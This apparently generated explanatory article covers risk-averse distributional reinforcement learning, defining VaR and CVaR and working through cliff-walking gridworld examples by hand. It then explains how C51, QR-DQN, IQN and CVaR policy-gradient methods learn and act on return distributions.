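# Risk-averse reinforcement learning from return distributions, and what cliff-walking gridworlds show about it

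## Returns, lower tails and the cliff-walking grid

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act over a series of steps. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and its usual goal is the highest total reward on average. However, a way of acting that almost always goes well and occasionally goes terribly can have the same average as one that is always middling. A patient or a passenger in a self-driving car experiences only one outcome, and so has good reason to prefer the steadier option. Risk-averse reinforcement learning replaces the average with a criterion that gives bad outcomes more weight.

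Work of this kind goes back at least to 1972, when Howard and Matheson optimised an exponential utility of the reward. *Risk-averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Stanko and Macek, 2019) lists criteria that later researchers tried, including the worst case and the mean under a limit on variance. Distributional reinforcement learning, a family of algorithms developed since 2017, learns the whole probability distribution of the total reward, whereas older methods learned only its mean. An agent can then try to optimise almost any statistic of that distribution. A common choice is conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst few percent of outcomes.

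The usual toy problem for these methods is a grid with a cliff along one side. The agent must choose between a short path along the edge and a longer path away from it. The grid is small enough that one can work out by hand what a risk-averse method should do before looking at what any algorithm does.

### States, policies and returns

The underlying mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action, and a discount factor γ. On a grid, the state is the cell where the agent stands, and the actions are moves up, down, left and right. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, regardless of how the agent reached that state.

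A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy picks one action in each state, and a random policy spreads probability over several. Most of reinforcement learning uses stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, because some stationary policy always achieves the best mean return. Stanko and Macek point out that this guarantee doesn't hold for conditional value at risk, where the best policy may also depend on the history of the episode.

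An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in it, usually with a discount on later rewards:

Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.95, a reward thirteen steps ahead counts for about half its value. Tasks that are sure to end, such as a walk to a goal cell, can also use γ = 1, which means no discounting. Higher returns are better. Some papers minimise costs instead, and a cost of 60 is a return of −60.

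The return Z is a random variable. Its randomness can come from the environment, when the same move from the same cell sometimes leads to different places, or from the policy, when the agent picks moves at random. The return distribution gives the probability of each return that a policy can produce from a given state and action. A risk-neutral agent considers only the mean of this distribution.

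### Two ways to measure a bad tail

A policy could have a return of 0 with probability 0.80, −10 with probability 0.15 and −50 with probability 0.05. These numbers come from *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions* (Oliveira, 2026), which states them as financial losses. The mean return is −4, and someone who saw only the mean would learn very little about the possible return of −50.

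The risk level α is the fraction of worst outcomes considered. The α-quantile of the return, called value at risk (VaR) in finance, is the smallest value z for which the return is z or lower with probability at least α. In the example, the VaR at α = 0.1 is −10, because the return is −50 with probability 0.05, which is less than α, and −10 or lower with probability 0.20, which is more.

VaR marks where the bad tail begins but doesn't measure how bad the outcomes in it are. If the −50 were −5,000, the VaR at α = 0.1 would still be −10. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, also note that the VaR of two portfolios together can be worse than the sum of their separate VaRs, which makes diversification look harmful, and that VaR can have many local optima, which makes it hard to optimise.

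Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Formally it is the average of the quantiles at all levels from 0 up to α:

CVaR = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR(u) du

where VaR(u) is the quantile at level u. At α = 1 the tail is the whole distribution and CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible return. A smaller α therefore means a more risk-averse agent.

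In the example, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of the −50, which has probability 0.05, and another 0.05 of probability from the −10s. The CVaR is the mean of those two halves, −30. Only a third of the probability at −10 counts, a detail that confuses people. A looser definition, "the mean of all returns at or below the VaR", includes all of the −10s and gives −20. Oliveira uses the example to make this point.

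The distinction does not matter for smooth distributions. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (another name for CVaR), observe that most of the competing definitions agree when losses are continuous but can differ when the distribution has jumps. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed in 1999 that there were no jumps, for simplicity. Their sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, derives the properties of CVaR for discrete losses too. Gridworld returns are discrete, since a path takes a whole number of steps and a fall has a fixed penalty, so the general definition is the one to use for cliff-walking.

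Rockafellar and Uryasev also found a way to compute CVaR without locating the VaR beforehand. Converted to returns, their formula is

CVaR = max over s of { s − E[(s − Z)⁺] / α }

where (s − Z)⁺ is the amount by which the return falls short of s, and zero when it does not. To see why this works, raise s a little. The first term grows at rate 1. The penalty grows at rate P(Z < s)/α, because only outcomes below s have a shortfall that gets larger. As long as less than a fraction α of outcomes lies below s, raising s pays; beyond that it does not. The best s is therefore the VaR. At that point the formula starts from the VaR and subtracts the average shortfall within the tail, which leaves the tail mean.

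In the example with α = 0.1, s = 0 gives 0 − 4/0.1 = −40. With s = −10, only the −50 outcome falls short, by 40 with probability 0.05, so the value is −10 − 2/0.1 = −30. With s = −50, the value is −50. The largest of these is −30, which is correct, and the formula splits the probability at −10 without a separate step. This is useful for reinforcement learning because, once s is fixed, only the mean of an ordinary function of the return remains, and standard algorithms can handle means.

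CVaR is also the lowest mean that an adversary can produce by rescaling the probabilities of the outcomes, if it may not multiply any of them by more than 1/α. In the example, the cap is a factor of ten. The adversary raises the probability of −50 from 0.05 to 0.5, assigns the remaining 0.5 to −10 and none to zero, and gets a mean of −30. Stanko and Macek credit Chow and colleagues (2015) with interpreting this as a form of robustness in reinforcement learning, since an agent that optimises CVaR is also preparing for an environment that differs, within limits, from the one where it trained.

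Notation varies confusingly between fields. Rockafellar and Uryasev work with losses and a confidence level of 0.90, 0.95 or 0.99. A confidence level of 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05 here. With losses or costs, every sign flips, so the upper tail is the bad one, a lower CVaR is better, and the maximum over s becomes a minimum.

### The standard cliff

Most later versions copy the grid in Example 6.6 of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, which uses it to compare two learning algorithms. *Cliff Walking*, the version in the widely used software library Gymnasium, has 4 rows and 12 columns. The start is the bottom-left corner, the goal is the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are the cliff. Every move earns −1, except that a move into the cliff earns −100 and puts the agent back at the start. The episode continues until the agent reaches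 the goal, and there is no discounting.

The shortest path goes up one cell, right eleven and down one, which takes 13 moves and gives a return of −13. Walking one row higher takes 15 moves, and walking along the top row takes 17. In the standard version, the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, so walking along the edge is safe as long as it never chooses to step off.

SARSA and Q-learning, the algorithms that Sutton and Barto compare, both keep a table of numbers Q(S, A). Each entry is an estimate of the mean return that follows action A in cell S. Suppose that the agent takes A in S, gets reward R, lands in S′ and picks A′ as its next action. The updates, with a step size η, are:

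SARSA: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + η [ R + γ Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A) ]

Q-learning: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + η [ R + γ max over a of Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A) ]

SARSA is named after the five variables in its update, S, A, R, S′ and A′. The step size is written η here, instead of the textbook's α, to avoid a clash with the risk level. The updates differ only in how they value the future. SARSA uses the value of the action the agent will take next, while Q-learning uses the value of the best available action, whether or not the agent takes it.

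This matters because both agents explore with an ε-greedy rule. With probability ε the agent picks one of the four moves at random, and otherwise it picks the move with the highest Q. In the textbook example, where ε is 0.1, Q-learning learns the values of the path along the edge and occasionally falls off because of its random moves. SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and collects more reward per episode during training. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) shows the same difference with ε = 0.3, where Q-learning walks directly above the cliff and SARSA takes a path farther from it.

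With ε = 0.1 and four moves to choose from, the agent makes a random move down on 2.5% of steps. The edge path crosses ten cells directly above the cliff, and the chance of passing all ten without a random move down is 0.975^10, or about 78%. More than one crossing in five therefore ends in a fall, which brings a penalty of 100 and sends the agent back to the start. The detour along the top row takes only four extra moves, so an agent that must keep making random moves and cares only about its average return should take the detour.

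SARSA's update gives no extra weight to bad outcomes, although the algorithm can look risk-averse and its path is sometimes described as the cautious one. The term Q(S′, A′) is a sample, and over many visits the table entry settles towards the plain mean over the agent's next actions. A variant called Expected SARSA replaces the sample with that mean, weighting each action by its probability under the current policy. Sutton and Barto reproduce a comparison by van Seijen and colleagues on the same cliff, in which Expected SARSA keeps SARSA's advantage over Q-learning. Expected SARSA also learns the safer path, so averaging over next actions is enough to explain why SARSA does.

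SARSA and Q-learning evaluate different policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the usual definitions. An on-policy method evaluates and improves the policy that generates its data, while an off-policy method learns about one policy from data generated by another. SARSA is on-policy, so its estimates include the effect of random missteps during exploration. Q-learning is off-policy and estimates how well the agent would do if it stopped exploring. Both maximise mean return, and each estimates it correctly for the policy it evaluates.

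The dependence on ε confirms this. If ε gradually decreases to zero, SARSA and Q-learning both end up on the edge path, as the textbook notes. An agent on that path falls about 2.5ε times per crossing on average, and each fall lowers the return by a bit over 100, while the path one row up takes only two extra moves. Roughly, then, the edge becomes the better choice on average, even for SARSA, once ε drops a little below 1%. A risk-averse agent would return to the edge only at a still smaller ε.

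### Without slips there is nothing to trade

After learning, an agent commonly follows a deterministic policy. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* mentions that Q-learning agents often make random moves during training but not during testing. On the standard grid, with a fixed start and no slips, a deterministic policy produces the same episode every time, so its return distribution assigns probability 1 to a single number.

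If a return is certain to be −13, its VaR is −13, and so is its CVaR at any α, because the average of any fraction of the worst outcomes is still −13. The same is true of every coherent risk measure, a class that includes CVaR. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Yu, Xiao and Ying, 2024) lists the conditions for coherence, and two of them imply this result. One is that multiplying all outcomes by a non-negative constant multiplies the risk by that constant, so, taking the constant to be zero, a certain zero has risk zero. Another is that adding a fixed amount to every outcome adds the same amount to the risk, so a certain outcome c has risk c. Entropic risk, (1/β) log E[exp(β × return)], is not coherent, but it also returns c for a certain c.

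All of these measures therefore rank the deterministic policies on the standard cliff by number of moves. The edge path returns −13, while the paths along higher rows return −15 and −17, so even the most risk-averse agent prefers the edge. If a CVaR-optimising algorithm learns to keep away from the edge here, the cause must be the random moves it made while learning or errors in its estimates. That behaviour may still be useful, but it does not show a willingness to accept a lower mean for less risk, because the longer path is no less risky.

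A risk-return trade-off requires the return to be random under the policies the agent is choosing between. One way to get this randomness is to keep the policy random, as with a fixed ε, and apply the risk measure to the resulting returns. The other is to make the ground slippery, so that the agent sometimes moves in a direction it didn't choose.

Gymnasium has an optional slippery cliff, off by default. According to EnvPool's *Toy Text*, the agent moves in the intended direction or in one of the two perpendicular directions, each with probability one third. An agent walking right along the row above the cliff therefore falls with probability one third at every step. Its expected loss is more than 33 points per step, while the whole shortest path loses only 13 points. Moving up from the same cell carries no risk of falling, so a risk-neutral agent will also leave that row, and avoiding the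 edge is not evidence of risk aversion. A test can separate the two kinds of agent only if the danger is large enough to worsen the lower tail of returns but small enough that the route along the edge still has the higher mean return.

### A three-by-three cliff, worked by hand

Yu and colleagues use a grid where the balance is about right. It is three-by-three, with the start at the bottom left, the goal at the bottom right and a single cliff cell between them. The only randomness on the grid is in the slippery cell directly above the cliff, where the agent falls with probability 0.2 each time it enters.

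The paper counts costs, so lower is better. Each step costs 10. A fall "results in a cost of 30" and sends the agent back to the start. The calculation below adds the 30 to the 10 for the step that led to the fall. The wording could also mean that the 30 replaces the 10, but the difference is modest.

The safe path goes up the left column, along the top row and down the right column. It takes six steps, never enters the slippery cell and always costs 60.

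The short path goes up one, right two and down one, through the slippery cell. Its four steps cost 40 if the agent doesn't fall. Each fall adds 50, made up of 20 for two steps and 30 for the fall itself, and returns the agent to the start. A policy that depends only on the current cell will then try the same path again. The total cost is therefore 40 with probability 0.8, 90 with probability 0.16, 140 with probability 0.032, and so on. The number of falls averages 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the mean cost is 40 + 0.25 × 50 = 52.5.

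A risk-neutral agent compares 52.5 with 60 and takes the short path. It pays more than 60 in one episode out of five.

Now apply CVaR once, to the cost of the whole episode. This is what the literature calls static risk; a nested measure, applied again at every step, can give different numbers. With α = 0.1 the relevant outcomes are the most expensive tenth. Episodes with two or more falls have probability 0.04. Their mean cost is 152.5: the two failed attempts cost 100, and then the agent is back at the start facing the usual 52.5. The remaining 0.06 of the tail comes from episodes that cost 90. The CVaR is

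(0.04 × 152.5 + 0.06 × 90) / 0.1 = 115,

nearly twice the cost of the safe path. The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula agrees. In its cost form it asks for the smallest value of t + E[(cost − t)⁺]/α. Trying t = 40 gives 165, t = 90 gives 115 and t = 140 gives 145, so the minimum sits at the VaR of 90. The loose definition, the mean of all costs of 90 or more, would have given 102.5.

For α of 0.2 or more there is a simple formula. The tail now contains every episode with a fall, plus enough clean episodes at 40 to make up the fraction α. Compared with a flat 40, the short path costs an extra 12.5 on average over all episodes, and all of that extra is inside the tail. Spread over a fraction α of episodes it amounts to 12.5/α, and so

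CVaR cost of the short path = 40 + 12.5/α for α ≥ 0.2.

This equals 60 when α = 0.625. Above that level the short path is better and below it the safe path is.

| Risk level α | CVaR cost, short path | CVaR cost, safe path | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the mean) | 52.5 | 60 | short |
| 0.8 | 55.6 | 60 | short |
| 0.625 | 60 | 60 | tie |
| 0.5 | 65 | 60 | safe |
| 0.2 | 102.5 | 60 | safe |
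| 0.1 | 115 | 60 | safe |
| 0.05 | 140 | 60 | safe |
| 0.01 | 190 | 60 | safe |

An agent does not need to be very risk-averse to choose the safe path here; it is enough to focus on the worse half of its outcomes. Yu and colleagues run their algorithm at α = 1 and α = 0.1, which lie well to either side of the threshold, and it learns the safe path at α = 0.1. Those two settings are enough to test whether a method responds to risk, but testing whether it switches in the right place would require runs closer to the threshold, say at 0.7 and 0.55.

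On the same grid, the VaR cost of the short path at α = 0.25 is 40, while the CVaR cost is 90. VaR is lower because four in five episodes cost exactly 40 and the falls all lie beyond the quantile. An agent minimising VaR at that level would therefore take the short path however much a fall cost.

Whether the risk-neutral and risk-averse agents choose different paths also depends on the slip probability p. The short path has a mean cost of 40 + 50p/(1 − p), which reaches the safe path's cost of 60 when p is 2/7, or about 0.29. Above that value, the risk-neutral agent also takes the safe path, so the test no longer distinguishes the agents. Lowering p also lowers the threshold in α. At p = 0.05 the threshold is about 0.13, so an agent that minimizes the mean cost of its worst fifth of outcomes would still take the short path.

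If the fall's cost of 30 replaces the step's cost of 10 instead of adding to it, a failed attempt costs 40 rather than 50. The short path then costs 40, 80, 120 and so on, with a mean of 50 and a CVaR cost of 100 at α = 0.1. The α at which the preferred path changes drops from 0.625 to 0.5, but the preferred paths at α = 1 and α = 0.1 stay the same.

Discounting also changes the figures slightly. Yu and colleagues use γ = 0.95, which lowers the cost of the safe path from 60 to about 53 and that of a clean run on the short path from 40 to about 37. If the agent incurs the cost of the fall on entering the slippery cell, the mean cost of the short path is about 48 and the switch between paths occurs at α ≈ 0.68.

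## How a return distribution is learned and used to choose actions

The hand calculation for the three-by-three cliff relied on knowing the slip probability. A learning agent usually has only its own experience, which it gains one transition at a time. Each transition consists of its cell, its move, the reward, and the next cell. Distributional methods build return distributions from these transitions much as SARSA and Q-learning build a table of means. The agent can then compute a CVaR from each distribution and use it to choose a move.

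### The distributional Bellman equation

SARSA's update depends on a relation called the Bellman equation: the mean return from a state and action equals the mean immediate reward plus γ times the mean return from whatever comes next. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, put whole distributions in place of the means:

Z(x, a) =ᴰ R + γ Z(X′, A′)

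Here R is the reward for taking action a in state x, X′ is the next state, and A′ is the action the policy picks there. The sign =ᴰ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution but can differ in any one episode. Versions of the equation date from the 1970s, but researchers had mostly used it for narrower purposes, including risk-sensitive control.

On the three-by-three cliff, the short and safe paths split at the cell above the start, which we call the fork. Without discounting, an agent that goes right from the fork gets −10 with probability 0.8 and then needs two more steps, which add −20 in total. With probability 0.2 it falls, gets −40 and returns to the start. Z(fork, right) is therefore −30 with probability 0.8, and otherwise −40 plus a new sample of the return from the start. If the agent always goes right at the fork, the return is −30, −80, −130 and so on, with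 probabilities 0.8, 0.16, 0.032 and so on. Going up from the fork and along the top row always gives −50.

The Z on the right-hand side is also unknown, so the agent starts with a guess for every state and action, replaces each guess with the distribution of R + γZ(X′, A′), and repeats. This replacement is called the distributional Bellman operator. If the first guess is zero everywhere, then after n rounds each entry is the distribution of the total discounted reward over the next n steps.

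For a fixed policy, the guesses converge to the true return distributions regardless of their starting values. The proof uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. For example, turning "−30 with probability 0.8 and −80 with probability 0.2" into "−30 with probability 1" means moving 0.2 of probability by 50, so the distance is 0.2 × 50 = 10. The distance also equals the average gap between the two quantile functions.

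Suppose two sets of guesses differ by at most d at any state and action. Multiplying the returns by γ shrinks every gap by the factor γ. Neither adding the same random reward to both nor averaging over the possible next states widens the gaps, so after one round the guesses differ by at most γd. An operator with this property is a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point, which every starting guess approaches. With γ = 0.95, the distance halves in about 14 rounds and falls to a hundredth of its initial size in about 90.

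Whether the operator brings two return distributions closer together depends on how distance is measured. Total variation measures only how much probability the distributions fail to share. If one return is always −10 and the other is always −11, their distributions share none. Discounting by 0.95 changes the returns to −9.5 and −10.45, whose distributions still share none, so the total variation distance stays the same.

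The argument fails when the policy is greedy, because the policy then changes with the estimates. A′ is now the action with the highest estimated mean in the next state, so a small error in a mean can switch the action and replace the whole distribution. Bellemare and colleagues give an example with two states. The first leads only to the second, which offers a choice between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 + ε or −1 + ε with equal probability. The gamble is better by ε on average. Suppose that ε = 0.01 and every estimate is right except the gamble's, which is 0.02 too low. The greedy operator then picks the certain 0 and copies it back to the first state, where the true distribution is the gamble's. This increases the distance between the estimated and true distributions from 0.02 to 1.

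The means still converge at the usual rate, and in the example the mean at the first state is off by only 0.01. The distributions approach those of policies with the best mean, though possibly a different such policy at each step. If only one policy has the best mean, its distribution is the limit. If several do, the estimate can alternate forever under some tie-breaking rules. On the three-by-three cliff, this could happen at a slip probability of 2/7, where both paths have a mean return of −60. The estimate at the start could then alternate between a guaranteed return of −60 and a distribution of returns from −40 downwards. This would not affect an agent that uses only means, but one that computes CVaR would get very different values from one round to the next.

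### Fixed returns, learned probabilities

A computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, so every practical method restricts the shape of the distributions it learns. C51, the algorithm that Bellemare and colleagues built, fixes a set of evenly spaced returns, called atoms, and learns a probability for each one. It modifies DQN, which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. For each action, C51's network outputs a score for each of the 51 atoms, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. In the paper's tests on Atari video games, the atoms ranged from −10 to 10.

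One update goes as follows.

1. The agent takes action a in state x, receives reward r and lands in x′. It finds the action a′ with the highest mean return in x′.
2. It moves every atom z of the distribution at (x′, a′) to r + γz, keeping its probability.
3. The moved atoms rarely coincide with the fixed ones, so the agent splits the probability of each between its two nearest fixed neighbours. If the atoms are Δ apart, a moved atom at y gives the neighbour z the share 1 − |y − z|/Δ. Anything beyond the end of the row goes to the last atom. This step is the projection.
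4. It adjusts the network so that its probabilities p for (x, a) move closer to the projected probabilities m, by reducing the cross-entropy loss −Σ mᵢ log pᵢ.

Suppose that the atoms are at every multiple of 20, and that the agent moves right from the fork without falling. The reward is −10 and the remaining return is −20, so the target is −30. This is halfway between the atoms at −40 and −20, so the projection assigns half of the probability to each. The mean is still −30, but the distribution now represents a certain return as uncertain. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) describes this as preserving the mean but overestimating the variance.

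The extra variance doesn't affect an agent that maximises the mean, but it can change the choice of one that maximises CVaR. Every step worth −10 adds another split, so over the six steps of the safe path a certain return of −60 becomes a distribution from 0 to −120. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of this distribution is about −79. The short path has fewer steps worth −10, and its CVaR worsens only from −65 to −77. The agent would therefore choose the short path, although the safe one is better at this α. At α = 0.1 it would still correctly choose the safe path, with a CVaR of about −103 compared with −128 for the short path. Atoms at every multiple of 10 would remove the error in this example, because every undiscounted return would land exactly on an atom. With a discount, some blurring remains, but it shrinks as the atoms get closer together.

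The range of the atoms also matters. If the atoms were 10 apart but stopped at −100, C51 would count every episode with two or more falls as −100, and the short path's CVaR at α = 0.1 would be −94 instead of −115. C51 needs a range wide enough to include the worst returns, so whoever sets it has to know roughly how bad they are.

The convergence proof for the operator uses the Wasserstein distance, while C51 minimizes a cross-entropy after a projection. Minimizing the Wasserstein distance directly can lead to the wrong distribution, because its gradient is biased when the agent estimates it from sampled transitions. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues (2018), in *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, resolved the mismatch between proof and algorithm by using the Cramér distance, which is the square root of the integrated squared difference between two cumulative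 distribution functions. For a fixed policy, the Bellman operator followed by the projection is a contraction in this distance, with factor √γ instead of γ. Rowland and colleagues also proved convergence for categorical algorithms that learn from samples.

C51's median score over 57 Atari games was 178% of a human baseline, against 79% for DQN. It chose actions by their mean return throughout, so its popularity had little to do with risk. Bellemare and colleagues left other uses of the distribution to future work.

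### Fixed probabilities, learned returns

Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, fixed the probabilities and learned the returns instead. Their algorithm, QR-DQN, represents a distribution by N returns θ₁, …, θ_N, each with probability 1/N. It needs no preset range and no projection onto fixed atoms, because the θs can move as low as needed to fit the data.

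The N values that come closest to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance are its quantiles at the midpoints of N equal slices of probability. The levels are τᵢ = (i − ½)/N, which for N = 5 means 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. To learn the quantile at level τ, the agent reduces the quantile-regression loss

ρ(u) = u × (τ − 1{u < 0}), with u = target − θ

where 1{u < 0} is 1 if the target is below the estimate and 0 otherwise. A target above the estimate costs τ per unit of distance, and a target below it costs 1 − τ. (The sentence that introduces the loss in the paper has the two weights the wrong way round, but the formula is right.) At τ = 0.1, targets below the estimate weigh nine times as much as targets above it. The estimate balances when one target in ten is below it, which is the definition of the 0.1-quantile.

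For a table of values, the update for one sampled transition is

θᵢ ← θᵢ + η (τᵢ − 1{r + γz′ < θᵢ})

where η is the step size and z′ is a random draw from the estimated distribution at the next state. Consider going right from the fork, again without discounting, with N = 5 and η = 5. Suppose that the lowest quantile, at level 0.1, currently stands at −50.

The agent slips and falls, receiving a reward of −40. The return drawn from the start's distribution is also −40, so the target is −80. Because this is below the current estimate of −50, the estimate changes by 5 × (0.1 − 1) = −4.5, to −54.5. If the agent had crossed safely, the target would have been −30, and the estimate would have risen by 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, to −49.5.

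Falls happen on one visit in five, so the average change at −50 is 0.2 × (−4.5) + 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.5 per visit, and the estimate drifts down. Once the rest of the table is accurate, only 4% of targets are below −80, so an estimate lower than that drifts back up. The estimate therefore settles around −80, the correct 0.1-quantile. The median estimate, with τ = 0.5, gives targets on both sides a weight of 0.5 and settles at −30.

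The size of the step doesn't depend on how far away the target is, so a target of −8,000 would also have moved the estimate by 4.5. An extreme outcome therefore shows up only in quantiles with low enough levels. With five quantiles, none of the levels is low enough to include the return of −130 after two falls.

QR-DQN replaces the table with a network that outputs N values per action. It compares each value with all N values at the next state, which is steadier than using a single draw, and smooths the loss near zero to help training. With N = 200, it reached a median score of 211% on Atari. For a fixed policy, the Bellman operator followed by this quantile approximation is provably a contraction in the Wasserstein distance that measures the largest gap between quantile functions. For control, QR-DQN still chooses the next action with the highest mean return, so the problem with greedy policies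 remains.

### An adjustable risk level, and current practice

QR-DQN's levels are fixed before training. The implicit quantile network (IQN) of Dabney and colleagues (2018) instead takes the level τ as an extra input and outputs the return at that level. During training, the agent draws levels at random between 0 and 1 and applies the same loss. To choose an action, it draws 32 levels and averages the outputs. Drawing the levels from [0, 1] gives an estimate of the mean, while drawing them from [0, α] gives an estimate of the CVaR at level α, so α alone sets the risk level. Other ways of drawing the levels give other risk measures, including risk-seeking ones.

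These methods date from 2017 and 2018 but are still among the standard methods. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches C51, QR-DQN, IQN and Rainbow, which combines C51 with several other improvements to DQN. *Plasticine* (2025), which is about how networks lose their ability to keep learning, describes C51 in an appendix, with its original projection and loss. Newer variants mostly change how the quantiles are fitted. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) lists networks that prevent quantiles from crossing, an error in which the estimate at level 0.2 is lower than the estimate at level 0.1. It also describes a 2025 method by Jullien and colleagues that learns quantiles together with expectiles, the analogue of quantiles for squared errors. *Quantile Q-Learning* itself applies quantile regression to learning from a fixed set of past data. These sources show that the methods are used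 in teaching and research, but not how often deployed systems use them.

### From quantiles to an action

With N learned quantiles, the CVaR is the mean of the lowest αN of them. If αN isn't a whole number, the last quantile counts only in part, as the probability at −10 did in the earlier example. With atoms, the agent adds up probability from the lowest atom until the total reaches α, then averages the returns over that portion, weighted by probability.

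The accuracy of the CVaR estimate is limited by the few quantiles in the tail. When the agent always goes right at the fork, the true CVaR there at α = 0.1 is −105. With N = 10 quantiles, the tail contains only one, at level 0.05. Its value is −80, so the estimate leaves out every episode with more than one fall. With N = 100, the ten lowest quantiles are one at −180, three at −130 and six at −80, and their mean is exactly −105. At α = 0.01, even 100 quantiles would leave only one in the tail.

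The simplest way to act on these numbers is to compute the CVaR of each action in the current state and take the one with the highest value. At the fork with α = 0.1, the CVaR is −105 for right and −50 for up, so the agent goes up. Lim and Malik, in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (2022), call this Markov action selection, because the choice depends only on the current state and not on the reward collected so far. An agent that has already fallen twice therefore makes the same choice at the fork as one that has just set out.

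Some agents could use this rule only for acting. They would train QR-DQN as usual, with the mean deciding the next action in the training target, and look at the tails afterwards. The learned distribution for "right" then describes an agent that goes right once and follows the risk-neutral policy from then on, which may not be what the agent does. IQN, in its risk-sensitive experiments, used the rule in the training target too, so that A′ is the action with the best CVaR in the next state:

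A′ = the action a′ that maximises CVaR[Z(X′, a′)]

If learning converges, the distributions describe the policy the agent follows. However, Lim and Malik prove that this policy can be optimal for neither static nor nested CVaR.

The two uses can lead to different choices on the three-by-three cliff. When the target uses the mean, the learned distribution is based on the agent trying the short path again after a fall, as in the hand calculation, so the agent goes right when α is above 0.625 and up when α is below it.

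With CVaR in the target, the consequences of a fall depend on what the agent currently prefers at the fork. If it prefers up, the return after a fall always totals −100: −40 for the fall, −10 to get back to the fork and −50 for the rest of the safe path. For α of 0.2 or more, the CVaR of going right is then −30 − 14/α, and up remains better for any α below 0.7. If the agent prefers right, a fall leads to another attempt at the short path, and right remains better for any α above 0.625. When α is between 0.625 and 0.7, either preference can therefore persist, and the agent's initial estimates determine which one it settles on. The difference is small on this grid. At α = 0.65, always taking the short path has a CVaR of −59.2 from the start, against −60 for the safe path. The risk-neutral operator avoids this ambiguity because its means converge to the same values whatever the initial estimates.

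### Changing the policy directly

The other main approach adjusts the policy directly, instead of picking the best action from a table or a network's outputs. The policy chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend smoothly on parameters w, for example through a softmax over one number per state and action. A policy-gradient method calculates how a small change in w would affect the objective, then adjusts w in the direction that improves it.

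For the mean return, the classic rule raises the probability of the actions in an episode in proportion to the episode's return. The rule for CVaR, which Yu and colleagues take from a 2015 paper by Tamar and colleagues, looks like this in terms of returns:

∇CVaR = (1/α) E[ (Z − q) × 1{Z < q} × ∇ log P(episode) ]

Here q is the VaR and P(episode) is the episode's probability under the current policy. The environment's probabilities don't depend on w, so the last factor reduces to a sum over the actions taken, Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | xₜ). Since Z − q is negative in the tail, a step along the gradient makes bad episodes less likely, in proportion to how far their returns fall below the VaR.

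The formula follows from the Rockafellar-Uryasev expression, s − E[(s − Z)⁺]/α, which is largest at s = q. A small change in s near this maximum barely changes the expression, so the gradient has no term for the change in the VaR and depends only on the average shortfall below q. An episode above q has no shortfall, so making it slightly more or less likely doesn't affect that average.

Most episodes therefore contribute nothing. If the agent on the three-by-three cliff takes the short path, the VaR at α = 0.1 is −90. Episodes without a fall have returns above the VaR, and episodes with one fall have returns equal to it, so both have zero weight. The agent learns only from episodes with two or more falls, which make up 4% of the total. Several later methods try to reduce this waste.

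One remedy is to estimate the tail from a learned distribution, so that the agent doesn't have to wait for bad episodes. Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, do this for robots with continuous actions, where an agent cannot compare every action. One network, the critic, learns the return distribution and represents it by 51 samples. Another, the actor, outputs an action and adjusts it in the direction that raises the mean of the lowest samples. Their α scale is reversed, so zero is risk-neutral. The method uses the tail of the return from the current state on, without the reward collected earlier. It is therefore closer to Markov action selection than to the gradient above, although it is a policy-gradient method.

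The categorical distributional policy gradient (CDPG) of Yu and colleagues is designed to optimize the static CVaR of the whole episode's return. Each iteration has three parts.

First, the agent evaluates its current policy by repeatedly applying the Bellman operator and the C51 projection until it has a distribution over atoms for every state and action. Unlike C51, it averages the return distributions of the possible next actions, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so the convergence result for a fixed policy applies.

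Next, it runs an episode and works out how a change in w would alter the probability of each atom. Suppose a change makes "right" slightly more likely at the fork and "up" slightly less likely. A little probability then moves from the return distribution of "up" to that of "right". Adding the reward collected before the fork, with the appropriate discounting, gives the change in the distribution of the whole episode's return. Yu and colleagues prove that summing these changes over all the states in an episode, then averaging over episodes, gives the exact gradient of the return distribution. When the distribution is made of atoms, this gradient consists of one gradient ∇pᵢ for each probability pᵢ.

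Last, the agent inserts these into the CVaR gradient, which becomes a finite sum:

∇CVaR = (1/α) Σᵢ ∇pᵢ × (zᵢ − q) × 1{zᵢ < q}

and takes a step. (The paper works with costs, so there the sum runs over atoms above the quantile and the step goes downhill.)

The sum still uses only the tail, but now of the learned distribution. An episode that crosses safely still contributes to the gradient because it visits the fork, where the distribution for "right" includes the returns from falls. However, the agent must evaluate its policy again after every change.

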